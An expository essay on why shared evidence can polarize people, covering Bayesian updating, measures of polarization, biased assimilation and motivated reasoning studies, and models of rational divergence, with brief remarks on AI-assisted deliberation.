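# Why shared evidence can drive people apart, and what that means for AI-assisted deliberation

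## What it means for shared evidence to divide people

People who disagree about a question sometimes end up further apart after seeing the same evidence. In the starkest form of this, which psychologists call belief polarization, two people with opposing beliefs look at the same information and both become more confident in their own belief. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two doctors whose patient has one of two diseases. Dr. A leans toward Disease 1 and Dr. B toward Disease 2. A cholesterol test comes back high, and after reading the result, each doctor is surer of his or her original diagnosis.

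Experiments on whether shared evidence drives people apart go back at least to a 1979 study of attitudes to the death penalty, and researchers still dispute how often it happens and why. Many psychologists have held that people interpret evidence in ways that protect their beliefs. Jern and colleagues argue that people who reason soundly can also move further apart if they start from different assumptions about what the evidence means. The political scientist Alexander Coppock doubts that this is common. In the many randomized experiments behind Coppock (2021), *Persuasion in Parallel*, people who disagree shift in the same direction by a similar small amount. Choosing between these views is hard without first defining "further apart". Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, count nine different things that researchers have called polarization, and say the list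 is incomplete.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, is the usual standard for how a belief should change in response to new evidence. It has two inputs, the prior and the likelihood ratio. A person's prior is the probability they assign to a claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a test comes back positive for 80% of people who have a disease and 20% of people who don't, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4.

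Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The probability that both hold equals P(H|E) × P(E), the probability of the evidence times the probability of the claim given the evidence. It also equals P(E|H) × P(H). Setting the two expressions equal gives Bayes' rule for H. Doing the same for "not H", and dividing one equation by the other, makes P(E) cancel:

$$\frac{P(H|E)}{P(\text{not }H|E)} = \frac{P(E|H)}{P(E|\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

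The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.8 means odds of 4. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds. The theorem determines how a person's prior combines with their interpretation of the evidence. As *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs* (Bullock, 2007) stresses, it does not determine what the prior should be or how the person should interpret the evidence.

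The likelihood ratio does determine the direction in which a person's belief moves. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. The prior doesn't affect the direction, except that a prior of 0 or 1 won't move at all. So two people who agree on the likelihood ratio must move in the same direction, however far apart they began.

So the two doctors must disagree about what high cholesterol indicates. Jern and colleagues describe how this could happen without either doctor being foolish. Suppose high cholesterol is most probable when a patient has Disease 1 and low blood sugar, or Disease 2 and high blood sugar. If Dr. A expects low blood sugar and Dr. B expects high, the same result favors Disease 1 for Dr. A and Disease 2 for Dr. B. Their beliefs about blood sugar are background assumptions, meaning beliefs about something other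 than the disputed claim. Henderson (2026), in *Polarization and Disagreement*, gives the example of two detectives with a letter in cramped handwriting. Both think the culprit wrote it, but one associates the handwriting with suspect A and the other with suspect B.

### A gap that grows while both people move the same way

Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio will move in the same direction, but the gap between them can still widen. Suppose Ana and Ben read a study of whether a job-training scheme works. Ana starts with a probability of 0.5 that it does, and Ben with 0.1. Both think a scheme that works would be four times as likely to produce the study's result as one that doesn't. Ana's odds rise from 1 to 4, a probability of 0.80, and Ben's from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 0.31. Although Ben's probability has roughly tripled, the gap between them has grown from 0.40 to 0.49.

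This happens because the probability scale compresses differences near its ends. Taking the logarithm of the odds removes the compression, because multiplying the odds then becomes adding a fixed amount. Arbital's online guide *Bayes' rule* explains that, in base 2, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds one unit (a "bit") wherever a person starts. A ratio of 4 adds two bits. Ana goes from 0 to 2 and Ben from −3.17 to −1.17, so the distance between them on this scale stays the same. The last column below includes a second, independent study of equal strength.

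| | Before | After one study | After two studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's probability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Ben's probability | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Gap in probability | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Gap in log-odds (bits) | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

An experimenter who stopped after one study would report that the evidence had driven Ana and Ben apart, and one who stopped after two would report that it had brought them together. Neither report would reveal anything about how well they reason. (Theorems on long-run agreement say when such gaps must eventually close, under conditions that Bullock thinks political disputes almost never meet.)

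The choice of scale also matters for Coppock's claim. He pictures the groups as two parallel lines that start at different heights, respond to information with the same slope, and so continue to disagree. But lines that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another. In percentage points, Ana rose by 30 and Ben by 21, so Ana, the less skeptical reader, seems to have responded more strongly, even though both added exactly two bits. Coppock makes a similar point, that information can have equal effects on people's underlying attitudes but unequal effects on the survey answers that measure them.

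### Four outcomes that go by one name

**Opposite movement** is about direction only. For two people A and B, Jern and colleagues define it as the case where

$$[P_A(H|E)-P_A(H)] \times [P_B(H|E)-P_B(H)] < 0,$$

meaning that one person's belief rises and the other's falls. When both change in the same direction, that is parallel updating. Belief polarization is one kind of opposite movement, but so is a meeting in the middle, where someone at 0.9 drops to 0.7 and someone at 0.2 rises to 0.4. Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio can do neither. Anyone who takes polarization as a sign of bad reasoning, on the ground that the evidence must point one way, ought to be equally suspicious of two opponents who each give some ground.

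This argument applies only to a single claim that is either true or false, and many disputes are about a quantity. In the standard model of learning about a quantity, which Bullock sets out, a person's new estimate is a weighted average of their old estimate and the reported figure, with more weight on whichever is more precise. Suppose one person guesses 12, another guesses 25, and a study reports 15. If each trusts the study as much as their own guess, their new estimates are 13.5 and 20. They move in opposite directions even though they read the study the same way, and the gap between them halves.

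Opposite movement also differs from backlash, which means moving against the direction of the evidence one was shown. Mixed evidence, such as one study on each side, has no single direction, so two people can move apart without backlash from either. Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for backlash in three survey experiments and found none, as they report in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

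**A larger gap** means that two people's answers are farther apart, which can happen even with parallel updating, as in the case of Ana and Ben. For more than two people, **a larger spread** means a larger standard deviation of the group's answers. (Bramson and colleagues classify the standard deviation as "dispersion" and use "spread" for the distance between the two most extreme people.) Spread doesn't depend on who belongs to which political camp, whereas **a larger partisan gap** means a larger difference between the average answers of two camps.

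The partisan gap can change while the spread stays the same. If two Democrats and two Republicans answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and each party has one member at 2 and one at 6, both parties average 4. The partisan gap is then zero, and the spread is 2. If the Democrat at 6 and the Republican at 2 trade places, the partisan gap rises to 4 but the spread is still 2. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (Rekker, 2024) summarizes research in which the overall variation in Americans' attitudes stayed roughly constant while Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative. Whether Americans "polarized" over that period depends on which measure one uses.

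### Beliefs, attitudes and dislike

It also matters whether people have moved apart in their factual beliefs (such as how much of the federal budget goes to defense), their policy attitudes (such as whether to spend more), or their dislike of the other side. Political scientists usually call division over policy "ideological polarization" and mutual dislike "affective polarization". Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, estimates the two separately for 92 countries.

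Evidence bears most directly on factual beliefs, because evaluations also depend on values. Bullock points out that if a president's economic policies suit Republican values and offend Democratic ones, members of the two parties can interpret every economic figure identically and still rate the president differently, with no error on either side.

Haaland and Roth (2021), in *Beliefs About Racial Discrimination and Support for Pro-Black Policies*, directly tested the link between facts and policy. They told 1,382 Americans about an experiment in which researchers had answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, identical except for the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names had to be sent out ten times on average to get one callback, and respondents guessed the number for black-sounding names. Democrats' guesses were higher than Republicans' by seven résumés on average.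 Haaland and Roth then told a random half of the sample the true figure, 15. To check whether people had learned something about discrimination or were just repeating a number, they also asked about requests to rent rooms on Airbnb. People who had guessed too low on the résumés raised their estimate of how often hosts turned down guests with black-sounding names, by 4.2 percentage points, and people who had guessed too high lowered theirs by 5.8. This kind of opposite movement is benign because it brought people's beliefs closer together.

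The evidence had almost no effect on support for hiring preferences, job assistance or name-blind recruitment, either among people who had underestimated discrimination or among people who had overestimated it. The one exception was that those who had underestimated it gave somewhat more to a civil rights organization. Haaland and Roth suggest that people who had overestimated discrimination may have thought the true level was still bad enough to justify the policies. That is a sensible response, so a failure of attitudes to converge is weak evidence of stubbornness.

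Rekker's experiment covered more issues and also measured dislike. Rekker randomly divided 2,054 American voters into three groups and gave one group a fact on each of four issues: income differences, immigration, climate change and defense spending. The facts narrowed the distance between the parties' ideals on two issues (how unequal incomes should be, and what share of the budget should go to defense), but did not narrow the partisan gap in policy attitudes on any of the four. Dislike was mostly unchanged, though it rose on defense spending. These null results are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because both parties already had a fairly accurate idea of the immigration numbers, which left little disagreement for that fact to remove. Rekker also inferred whether people believed the facts from the shift in their ideals, rather than asking them directly.

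In other studies, shared evidence did change attitudes. Haaland and Roth report that in their earlier experiment on immigration, research evidence about its labor market effects narrowed disagreement in both beliefs and attitudes. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem had people engage with balanced facts about gun control, and their policy views became more moderate. Aharon (2025) reports in *Bridging Political Debates* that the change was still there a month later. A plausible explanation is that evidence changes people's attitudes when those attitudes depend on the facts in question. Someone who opposes immigration because it might lower wages has a reason to reconsider on learning that it doesn't, whereas a better estimate of discrimination is irrelevant to someone who objects in principle to racial preferences in hiring.

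Shared evidence can reasonably be expected to shrink gaps in factual belief, at least where people agree on what the evidence means, though even then the gap between the probabilities they assign may widen before it narrows. It should reduce spread and the partisan gap to the extent that these come from people knowing different things. There is less reason to expect it to narrow gaps in policy attitudes, and less still to expect it to reduce dislike, unless the evidence is about the opponents themselves. Research described by the University of Michigan suggests that correcting false beliefs about the other side's competence and trustworthiness can make people less inclined to keep their distance, without ending the dislike.

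These distinctions also apply to artificial intelligence, which people can use to get evidence in at least three ways. An AI advisor is a single system that a user consults about a question. Two users who consult the same advisor may receive different answers, and then they no longer have shared evidence. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who decides, so judges who disagree at the outset all see the same mixed evidence. An AI mediator helps a group hold a discussion, or drafts statements that everyone in the group might accept. People can accept a common statement without changing their beliefs about the facts.

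## The view that people bend evidence to protect their beliefs

Two people who disagree about a true-or-false claim can move in opposite directions only if they differ over what the evidence indicates. Many psychologists trace that difference to the beliefs themselves. On their account, someone who thinks the death penalty deters murder will tend to find a study sound if it supports that view and flawed if it doesn't, and so will feel more certain after reading one study on each side. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, in which people judge evidence by how well it fits their belief, then use that judgment to strengthen the belief. In the classic demonstration, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies.

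### Two invented studies of the death penalty

Lord and his coauthors first asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they favored the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their views. The researchers then picked 48 students whose answers were strong and consistent, half of them supporters and half opponents.

Each student read about two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found evidence that it doesn't. The studies also differed in method. One tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither side always had the better design.

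As Guess and Coppock describe the procedure, each student first read a card giving only a study's result, and rated how much it had changed their attitude to the death penalty and their belief about deterrence, on a scale from −8 to +8. A second card described the study's method and some criticisms of it. The student rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining those ratings, and again rated the change in their views. The student then repeated these steps with the other study.

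Guess and Coppock later updated the materials for their own experiment, and their version gives an idea of what the students saw. In one study, the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate in eight of ten pairs of neighboring states. Critics object that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite. The study's researchers reply that they tried another set of states and found the same pattern in seven of ten pairs. One reader could decide that the second set settles the matter, and another that comparing neighboring states can't establish anything.

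The students' ratings depended heavily on which side they were on. For quality, supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed much the same pattern. But only supporters liked the study that agreed with them. Opponents were lukewarm about theirs and strongly disliked the other one.

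The table gives the students' own reports of how their attitudes changed. Positive numbers mean a shift in favor of the death penalty.

| What the student had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Bare result: it deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Bare result: it doesn't | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| *Both results combined* | *+0.6* | *−0.5* |
| Details and criticisms of the study that found deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
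| Details and criticisms of the study that didn't | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| *Both sets of details combined* | *+1.5* | *−1.7* |

The last row shows the famous result. After seeing the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. Their beliefs about deterrence also moved apart, by +1.4 for supporters and −1.8 for opponents.

The top half of the table is less well known. As Guess and Coppock point out, both groups responded to each bare result by moving in the direction it pointed. Each group did move further for the result it liked, which is why the combined figures already differ in sign. But the groups moved in opposite directions over the same study only once they had read the details and criticisms. Supporters who had just read about the study *against* deterrence said they were now 0.7 points more in favor of the death penalty. (This is not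 clearly backlash, because the card also contained criticisms of that study, which a supporter could count as points for his or her own side.)

This timing supports the psychological account, since a hostile reader can find much more to dispute in a description of a study's method and weaknesses than in a bare result. It is less certain how much the students' views changed, because the study relied on their own reports of change and had no control group. Later replications that measured attitudes before and after the reading did not find the polarization.

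### How a belief affects the judgment of evidence

Lord and his coauthors thought that people accept evidence at face value when it supports their beliefs and examine it critically when it contradicts them. The acceptance is easy to explain, because someone who expected a result has no particular reason to ask what else might have produced it, just as few people add up a restaurant bill that comes to roughly what they expected.

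Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed a model of why people work harder to examine arguments that conflict with their beliefs. Reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument is compatible with them, the reader simply evaluates it. If it isn't, the reader deliberately searches memory for material that would undermine it, then combines what they find with any other considerations. Even if the reader weighed all of this fairly, the result would be lopsided, because only the incompatible argument set off a search for flaws.

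This model predicts that people will spend longer on arguments they disagree with and will have more to say about them. Other explanations don't predict this. For example, if people just know more facts that favor their own side, they should recall about the same amount whichever argument they are reading.

To test the model, Edwards and Smith surveyed 112 University of Michigan undergraduates and chose seven issues that divided them, including the death penalty and adoption by gay couples. Some weeks later, 54 students read a short argument for each side of each issue on a computer, which recorded their reading times. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because it will sometimes kill innocent people. The students rated the strength of each argument and then listed the thoughts that had occurred to them. In this experiment and a second one, people spent longer on arguments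 they disagreed with, thought of more refutations of them, and judged them weaker. Emotional conviction affected both the size and form of the bias.

The experiments don't show that people *want* to reach a particular conclusion. Edwards and Smith say that their model has no explicit motivational component, and they leave open whether a wish to undermine the argument sets off the search. Surprise might be enough to start it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) also explains biased assimilation without appealing to emotion, attributing it to a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current belief. In its experiments, prompting people to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than telling them to be fair.

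People can also protect a belief by choosing what to read. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found in 2006 that people who could pick arguments about gun control or affirmative action from labeled sources tended to pick their own side's. This selection may well do more than biased interpretation to keep people apart in ordinary life, where nobody gives them a balanced pair of studies. But it can't explain the 1979 result, because every student read about both studies. When people choose different things to read, they no longer have shared evidence.

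### Protecting one's place in a group

None of this explains why a student would care enough about a question in criminology to defend a view on it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that on a few questions, a person's answer has come to signal loyalty to a group. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate. But someone whose opinion is wrong by the standards of friends and colleagues can lose their trust and even economic opportunities. So people have a strong incentive to read the evidence the way their group does, and almost no incentive to get the answer right. Kahan and his coauthors call this identity-protective cognition. It is a form of motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach a certain conclusion steers the reasoning.

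Proponents of this view think that bending evidence may be perfectly rational for the individual rather than stupid, although it is disastrous if everyone does it. They also think it is rare. Americans do not split along party lines over whether antibiotics work, and on most questions of fact, people at every level of scientific understanding tend to form views that fit the best evidence.

In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave Democrats and Republicans identical welfare policies, telling them either that most Democrats in Congress strongly supported the policy or that most Republicans did. Members of both parties liked the policy better when their own party supported it. Cohen's explanation is that people respond to a policy's social meaning, or how well it seems to fit the values they share with others. This is suggestive, but an endorsement is also information,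 so a voter who generally trusts a party's judgment on welfare has some reason to think better of a policy the party likes.

Kahan and his coauthors wanted a test with a right answer. They compared their theory, that people use their abilities to defend their group, with a popular alternative, that the public disagrees about scientific questions because it understands science poorly. People who are good with numbers should be more divided than everyone else if the theory is right, and less divided if the alternative is.

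The test was to interpret a small table of results. An example of the same kind appears in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*:

| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

The data favor gun control, since crime went up in 75% of the cities that had it (223 out of 298) and in 84% of those that didn't (107 out of 128). At a glance, gun control looks bad because crime went up in most of the cities that had it, and the groups differ in size, so that count is more than twice the count for cities without it. Swapping the two column headings reverses the right answer without changing any of the numbers.

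Kahan and his coauthors gave a problem like this to 1,111 American adults, whose numeracy they had measured with a set of word problems. Some people saw the numbers as results from a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and others saw the same numbers as results from a trial of a skin cream. The researchers varied the headings so that the ban or cream worked in one version and made things worse in the other.

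59% of people got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered correctly. In the gun version, only 57% of the most numerate tenth did, and the answers depended on politics. Partisans were more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their side than when it suited the other side, by an estimated 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 points for people with high numeracy.

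Their explanation resembles the one for disconfirmation bias. When the quick reading of the table is welcome, even a numerate person stops there. When it is unwelcome, the numerate person looks harder and finds the mistake, which a less numerate person can't do. Consistent with this, highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 points more likely than less numerate ones to get the right answer when it was that the gun ban reduced crime. When it was that the ban increased crime, their advantage was only 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For conservative Republicans, the advantage was 21 points when the ban increased crime and 3 points when it reduced crime.

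The result attracted a lot of attention, but it was statistically fragile. The extra polarization among numerate people was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. There was also an unexpected finding. People with average politics were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime. The researchers suggest that many people across the political spectrum simply expected a ban not to work. If expectations alone can change the answers that much, some of the partisan difference may also come from expectations rather than from loyalty. (Separating the two takes a different kind of experiment.)

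The part about numeracy has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent replication, in Australia, against six failed attempts and three mixed results. Kahan and Peters had argued that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures. Stagnaro and his coauthors therefore checked with one of the original researchers that their survey panel was representative enough, and registered their analysis in advance. They gave 2,355 Americans the same numbers, presented to each person as data on one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

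More numerate people did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the issue in the original experiment, the less numerate half showed a clear partisan bias, while the researchers detected none in the more numerate half.

But the basic bias was still there. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their political identity, and this gap fell only to 8.1 points after the researchers adjusted for what people already believed about the policy. So there is good evidence that partisans misread data in their favor, but little evidence that being good with numbers makes the bias worse.

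### Partisan bias across 51 experiments

The broadest evidence for the psychological account comes from *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* by Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), who combined 51 experiments on more than 18,000 Americans to examine whether one political side is more biased than the other. In their survey of 951 visitors to a psychology website, Democrats and Republicans each said the other side was the biased one.

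Ditto and his coauthors included only experiments with closely matched information. In these experiments, researchers might show people two versions of a study with identical methods and opposite results, as in the 1979 experiment, or attribute one policy to different parties, as Cohen did. If people rate the same methods as better when they like the result, the methods can't be the reason. Ditto and his coauthors left out studies in which the arguments for each side differed substantially, and gave Taber and Lodge's as an example.

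The average correlation between how welcome the information was and how favorably people judged it was 0.245. This is a moderate effect, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the ratings of welcome and unwelcome versions. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased. The pattern was consistent across topics and methods, so the ratings that Lord and his coauthors collected from 48 students were not a chance result.

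### When doubting a study is a mistake

This sort of bias isn't obviously a fault. If a study reported that smoking prevents lung cancer, most people would suspect the study, and they would be right to. Lord and his coauthors thought it was similarly reasonable for students who had good grounds for a belief to give less credit to a study that contradicted it. In their view, the students' mistake was to then use that judgment of the study as support for the belief that had produced it.

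Suppose that 60% of studies on deterrence are sound and always report the truth, while the other 40% are worthless and report either answer with equal probability. If the death penalty deters murder, a study will report that it does with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If it doesn't, a study will still report that it does with probability 0.2. A study that reports deterrence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favor of deterrence.

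A supporter starts out 80% confident in deterrence and an opponent 20% confident. Each reads one study that finds deterrence and one that finds the opposite.

| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in deterrence beforehand | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the study finding deterrence is sound | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Chance that the opposing study is sound | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Belief after both studies, by Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.20 |
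| Belief after both studies, if the reader counts the doubt twice | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The second and third rows come from applying Bayes' rule to each study separately. The supporter is right to think that the study that agrees with their belief is nearly twice as likely to be sound as the other. But the two studies together should leave that belief unchanged, because one multiplies the odds by 4 and the other divides them by 4.

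The last row shows what happens if the supporter treats 0.71 and 0.38 as independent facts about the studies and uses them to update again. The study that favors the supporter's view then seems to multiply the odds by 5.8, while the other seems to divide them by only 2.2. The supporter ends up at 0.91 and the opponent at 0.09. Both become more confident after reading perfectly balanced evidence because each used the same prior twice, first to grade the studies and then to combine them.

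The evidence is much stronger for the first step than for the second. The experiments that Ditto and his coauthors combined show that people grade evidence by how well it fits their politics, which can be reasonable. They don't show that people then become more confident. Ditto and his coauthors left out experiments that measured only people's general attitudes afterward, because changes in those attitudes are easier to explain without bias. Kahan's experiment doesn't show a rise in confidence either, because it tested whether people could read a table, not whether they changed their minds about guns. The 1979 study does address the second step, but it relies on 48 students' own reports of how their views had changed.

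Biased grading of evidence doesn't always lead to polarization, although Edwards and Smith describe polarization as its logical consequence. Guess and Coppock note that people can update on evidence even when they give it a low rating. Discounting a study moves its likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the study shifts the reader's belief less, but in the same direction. If everyone saw only the study that found deterrence, even a skeptical opponent would believe in deterrence slightly more. Discounting alone can push people apart only when the evidence is mixed, because each side can then discount the evidence against its view and accept the evidence for it.

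## The view that sound reasoners can draw opposite conclusions

A reader who discounts a study still moves toward its conclusion, only less far, but different background assumptions can move two readers in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob agree that white is ahead, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is. Alice therefore takes white's lead as a sign that Smith is the better player, while Bob takes it as a sign that Jones is.

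Both have read the board correctly, and neither needs to care who wins. They disagree because they hold different beliefs about another fact, which they could settle by asking Smith. Jern and colleagues think that some of the polarization psychologists have found may have the same form, with background assumptions that are harder to notice and check.

### When a background assumption can reverse the evidence

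Suppose the stronger player is ahead three-quarters of the time. For someone certain that Smith has white, a board with white ahead has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of Smith. For someone certain that Smith has black, the ratio is 1/3. Anyone less certain has to average over the two possibilities. If H is the claim that Smith is stronger, E is the board, and V is the background fact that Smith has white, then

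$$P(E|H) = P(E|H,V) \times P(V) + P(E|H,\text{not }V) \times P(\text{not }V),$$

as long as the choice of colors had nothing to do with skill. A spectator who is 80% sure that Smith has white gets 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The same sum for the case where Jones is stronger gives 0.35, so the ratio is 1.86. At 50% the ratio is exactly 1, and the board is no help at all. The direction in which a spectator moves therefore depends on their guess about the colors. Their previous opinion of Smith's chess doesn't affect it.

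In a diagram where each fact is a point and arrows run from causes to effects, Jern and colleagues show that two people who disagree about a background fact can move in opposite directions only if some path leads from that fact to the evidence without passing through the claim itself. Who has white affects the board directly, so there is such a path. There is also one in the case of the two doctors with the cholesterol result, because blood sugar affects cholesterol whichever disease the patient has.

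Suppose instead that the doctors disagree about the patient's family history. Suppose also that this history makes Disease 1 more likely but affects cholesterol only through the disease. The doctors will start with different probabilities for Disease 1. But among patients with the same disease, family history doesn't affect the test result, so both doctors must use the same likelihood ratio.

Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper, give a short proof. For a claim that is either true or false, two people A and B move in opposite directions exactly when

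$$[P_A(E|H) - P_A(E|\text{not }H)] \times [P_B(E|H) - P_B(E|\text{not }H)] < 0.$$

If the background fact affects the evidence only through the claim, the two brackets are equal, so their product is a square and can't be negative.

A path around the claim makes divergence possible but does not guarantee it. The condition also assumes that the two people agree on everything else, including how probable the evidence would be in each possible situation. This demanding assumption makes the result more interesting, since people who also disagree about those things can obviously reach any conclusion.

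Trust in a source is a common background assumption. In one example from Jern and colleagues, two managers consider promoting Carol, whose résumé mentions that she appears in *The Directory of Notable People*. If the directory is reputable, a qualified person is nine times as likely as an unqualified one to be in it. If it is a sham, only someone padding a résumé would mention it, and the entry is five times as likely to come from an unqualified person. If the managers disagree about the directory, they can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same line, as might two people who differ in how much they trust an AI system.

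### Alice, Bob and the experts

Jern and colleagues use Alice and Bob again to offer a different explanation of the 1979 death penalty study. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and Bob is 20% confident. The background variable is what most experts believe. Alice and Bob each think there is an 80% chance that most experts hold the opposite view.

The model assumes that researchers tend to find what they expect. A study nearly always gets the right answer when the experts are right, because the truth and their expectations both favor it. When the experts are wrong, their expectations favor the wrong answer, and a study could reach either conclusion. The table gives the probability that a study favors deterrence.

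| | Experts think it deters | Experts think it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It does deter | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It doesn't deter | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Alice and Bob read one study on each side. If the experts are right, the probability of this pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the experts are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Alice can now work through the four possibilities.

| Possibility | Alice's prior | Probability of the two results | Product |
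|---|---|---|---|
| It deters, and experts think so | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0144 |
| It deters, but experts think it doesn't | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.1600 |
| It doesn't deter, but experts think it does | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.0100 |
| It doesn't deter, and experts think so | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0144 |

The products add up to 0.1988, and the two rows in which the death penalty deters account for 0.1744 of that. Her new probability that it deters is therefore 0.1744/0.1988, or 0.88. Bob's priors are the reverse of hers, so his probability falls to 0.12.

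Conflicting studies are evidence that the experts are wrong, since studies would rarely conflict if the experts were right. Alice thinks the experts probably reject deterrence, so the conflict makes her more confident in it, while Bob thinks they probably accept it and becomes less confident. Unlike the reader in the previous section, neither has counted the same doubt twice. Here a single fact, the experts' opinion, affects both studies.

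Suppose Alice and Bob then learn that the experts do think the death penalty deters.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After the study that favors deterrence | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| After the opposing study as well | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| After learning that experts think it deters | 0.59 | 0.08 |

Both fall to below where they began. With the background question settled, they agree that the two studies have a likelihood ratio of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Had they learned that the experts reject deterrence, both would have risen, to 0.92 and 0.41. In log-odds, the distance between them grows from 4 bits to 5.7 when they read the studies and returns to 4 when they learn what the experts think, whichever view the experts hold. So the divergence came entirely from the background question and was not just an effect of the probability scale.

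The model also reproduces part of the sequence in the 1979 data. Each study on its own moves both people in the direction it points, and Alice moves further (in log-odds) for the study she agrees with. The students reacted to the bare results in much the same way. The model can't explain how they reacted to the details, because in the model a study against deterrence never makes a supporter more supportive. Jern and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch in the students' beliefs about deterrence, and note that it is hard to judge because the original paper gave no measure of variance.

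A bigger problem is the assumption that people think the experts are against them. If Alice and Bob each thought there was an 80% chance that the experts were on their own side, the same calculation would put them closer together, at 0.69 and 0.31. Lord and his coauthors chose their students partly for believing that the research supported their views, so those students probably didn't think most experts disagreed with them.

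Jern and colleagues' second model doesn't need this assumption. In it, people judge how strongly the death penalty deters on a scale from 1 to 4, then reduce this to a yes or no. Alice gives probability 0.6 to a very strong effect, 0.2 to a moderately strong one, and 0.1 to each of the two weaker levels. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. One study reports a very weak effect and the other a very strong one. Each study reports the true level 70% of the time and each wrong level 10% of the time, so the two middle levels become unlikely. Alice considers the very strong effect six times as probable as the very weak one, whereas her odds on the yes-or-no question were only 4 to 1. Her probability of "yes" therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.85, while Bob's falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

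Jern and colleagues ran simulations to find out whether such cases need carefully chosen numbers. They took the three arrangements of a claim, some evidence and one background variable that satisfy their path condition, and filled in the probabilities at random. In each trial, two simulated people agreed on how the facts were connected but had different priors. Each version had 20,000 trials, and the higher belief in the claim rose while the lower one fell in 4.8% to 11.7% of them, depending on the version.

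Divergence between sound reasoners is therefore not a fluke. But the simulations counted any change in probability larger than 0.00001, so they don't show that the divergence is usually large enough to matter. They also used random numbers, which are a poor guide to how often real disputes have this form. Jern and colleagues say one way to find out would be to compile a large collection of everyday problems.

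### Why a whole population might divide

Experimenters usually find that supporters, on average, become more supportive and opponents more opposed. The economists Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* that this is harder to explain than the divergence of a few pairs of people. If people's background assumptions were unrelated to which side they were on, many pairs would diverge, but just as many would converge, and the population as a whole would not polarize.

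Their main example is a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous on nuclear deterrence. Supporters and opponents read about a real incident in which a false alarm put the United States on heightened readiness for nuclear war for three minutes, until officials realized the mistake. Supporters came away more convinced that deterrence made the country safer, and opponents more convinced that it didn't. A reader could reasonably be alarmed that the warning system failed or reassured that the safeguards worked. But that doesn't explain why the people who were reassured were mostly those who already supported deterrence.

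Plous thought the participants wanted to protect their view. Benoît and Dubra point out that most of them already knew about the incident. People who thought safeguards mattered most would have found it reassuring when they first heard about it, and that reassurance may be part of why they supported deterrence.

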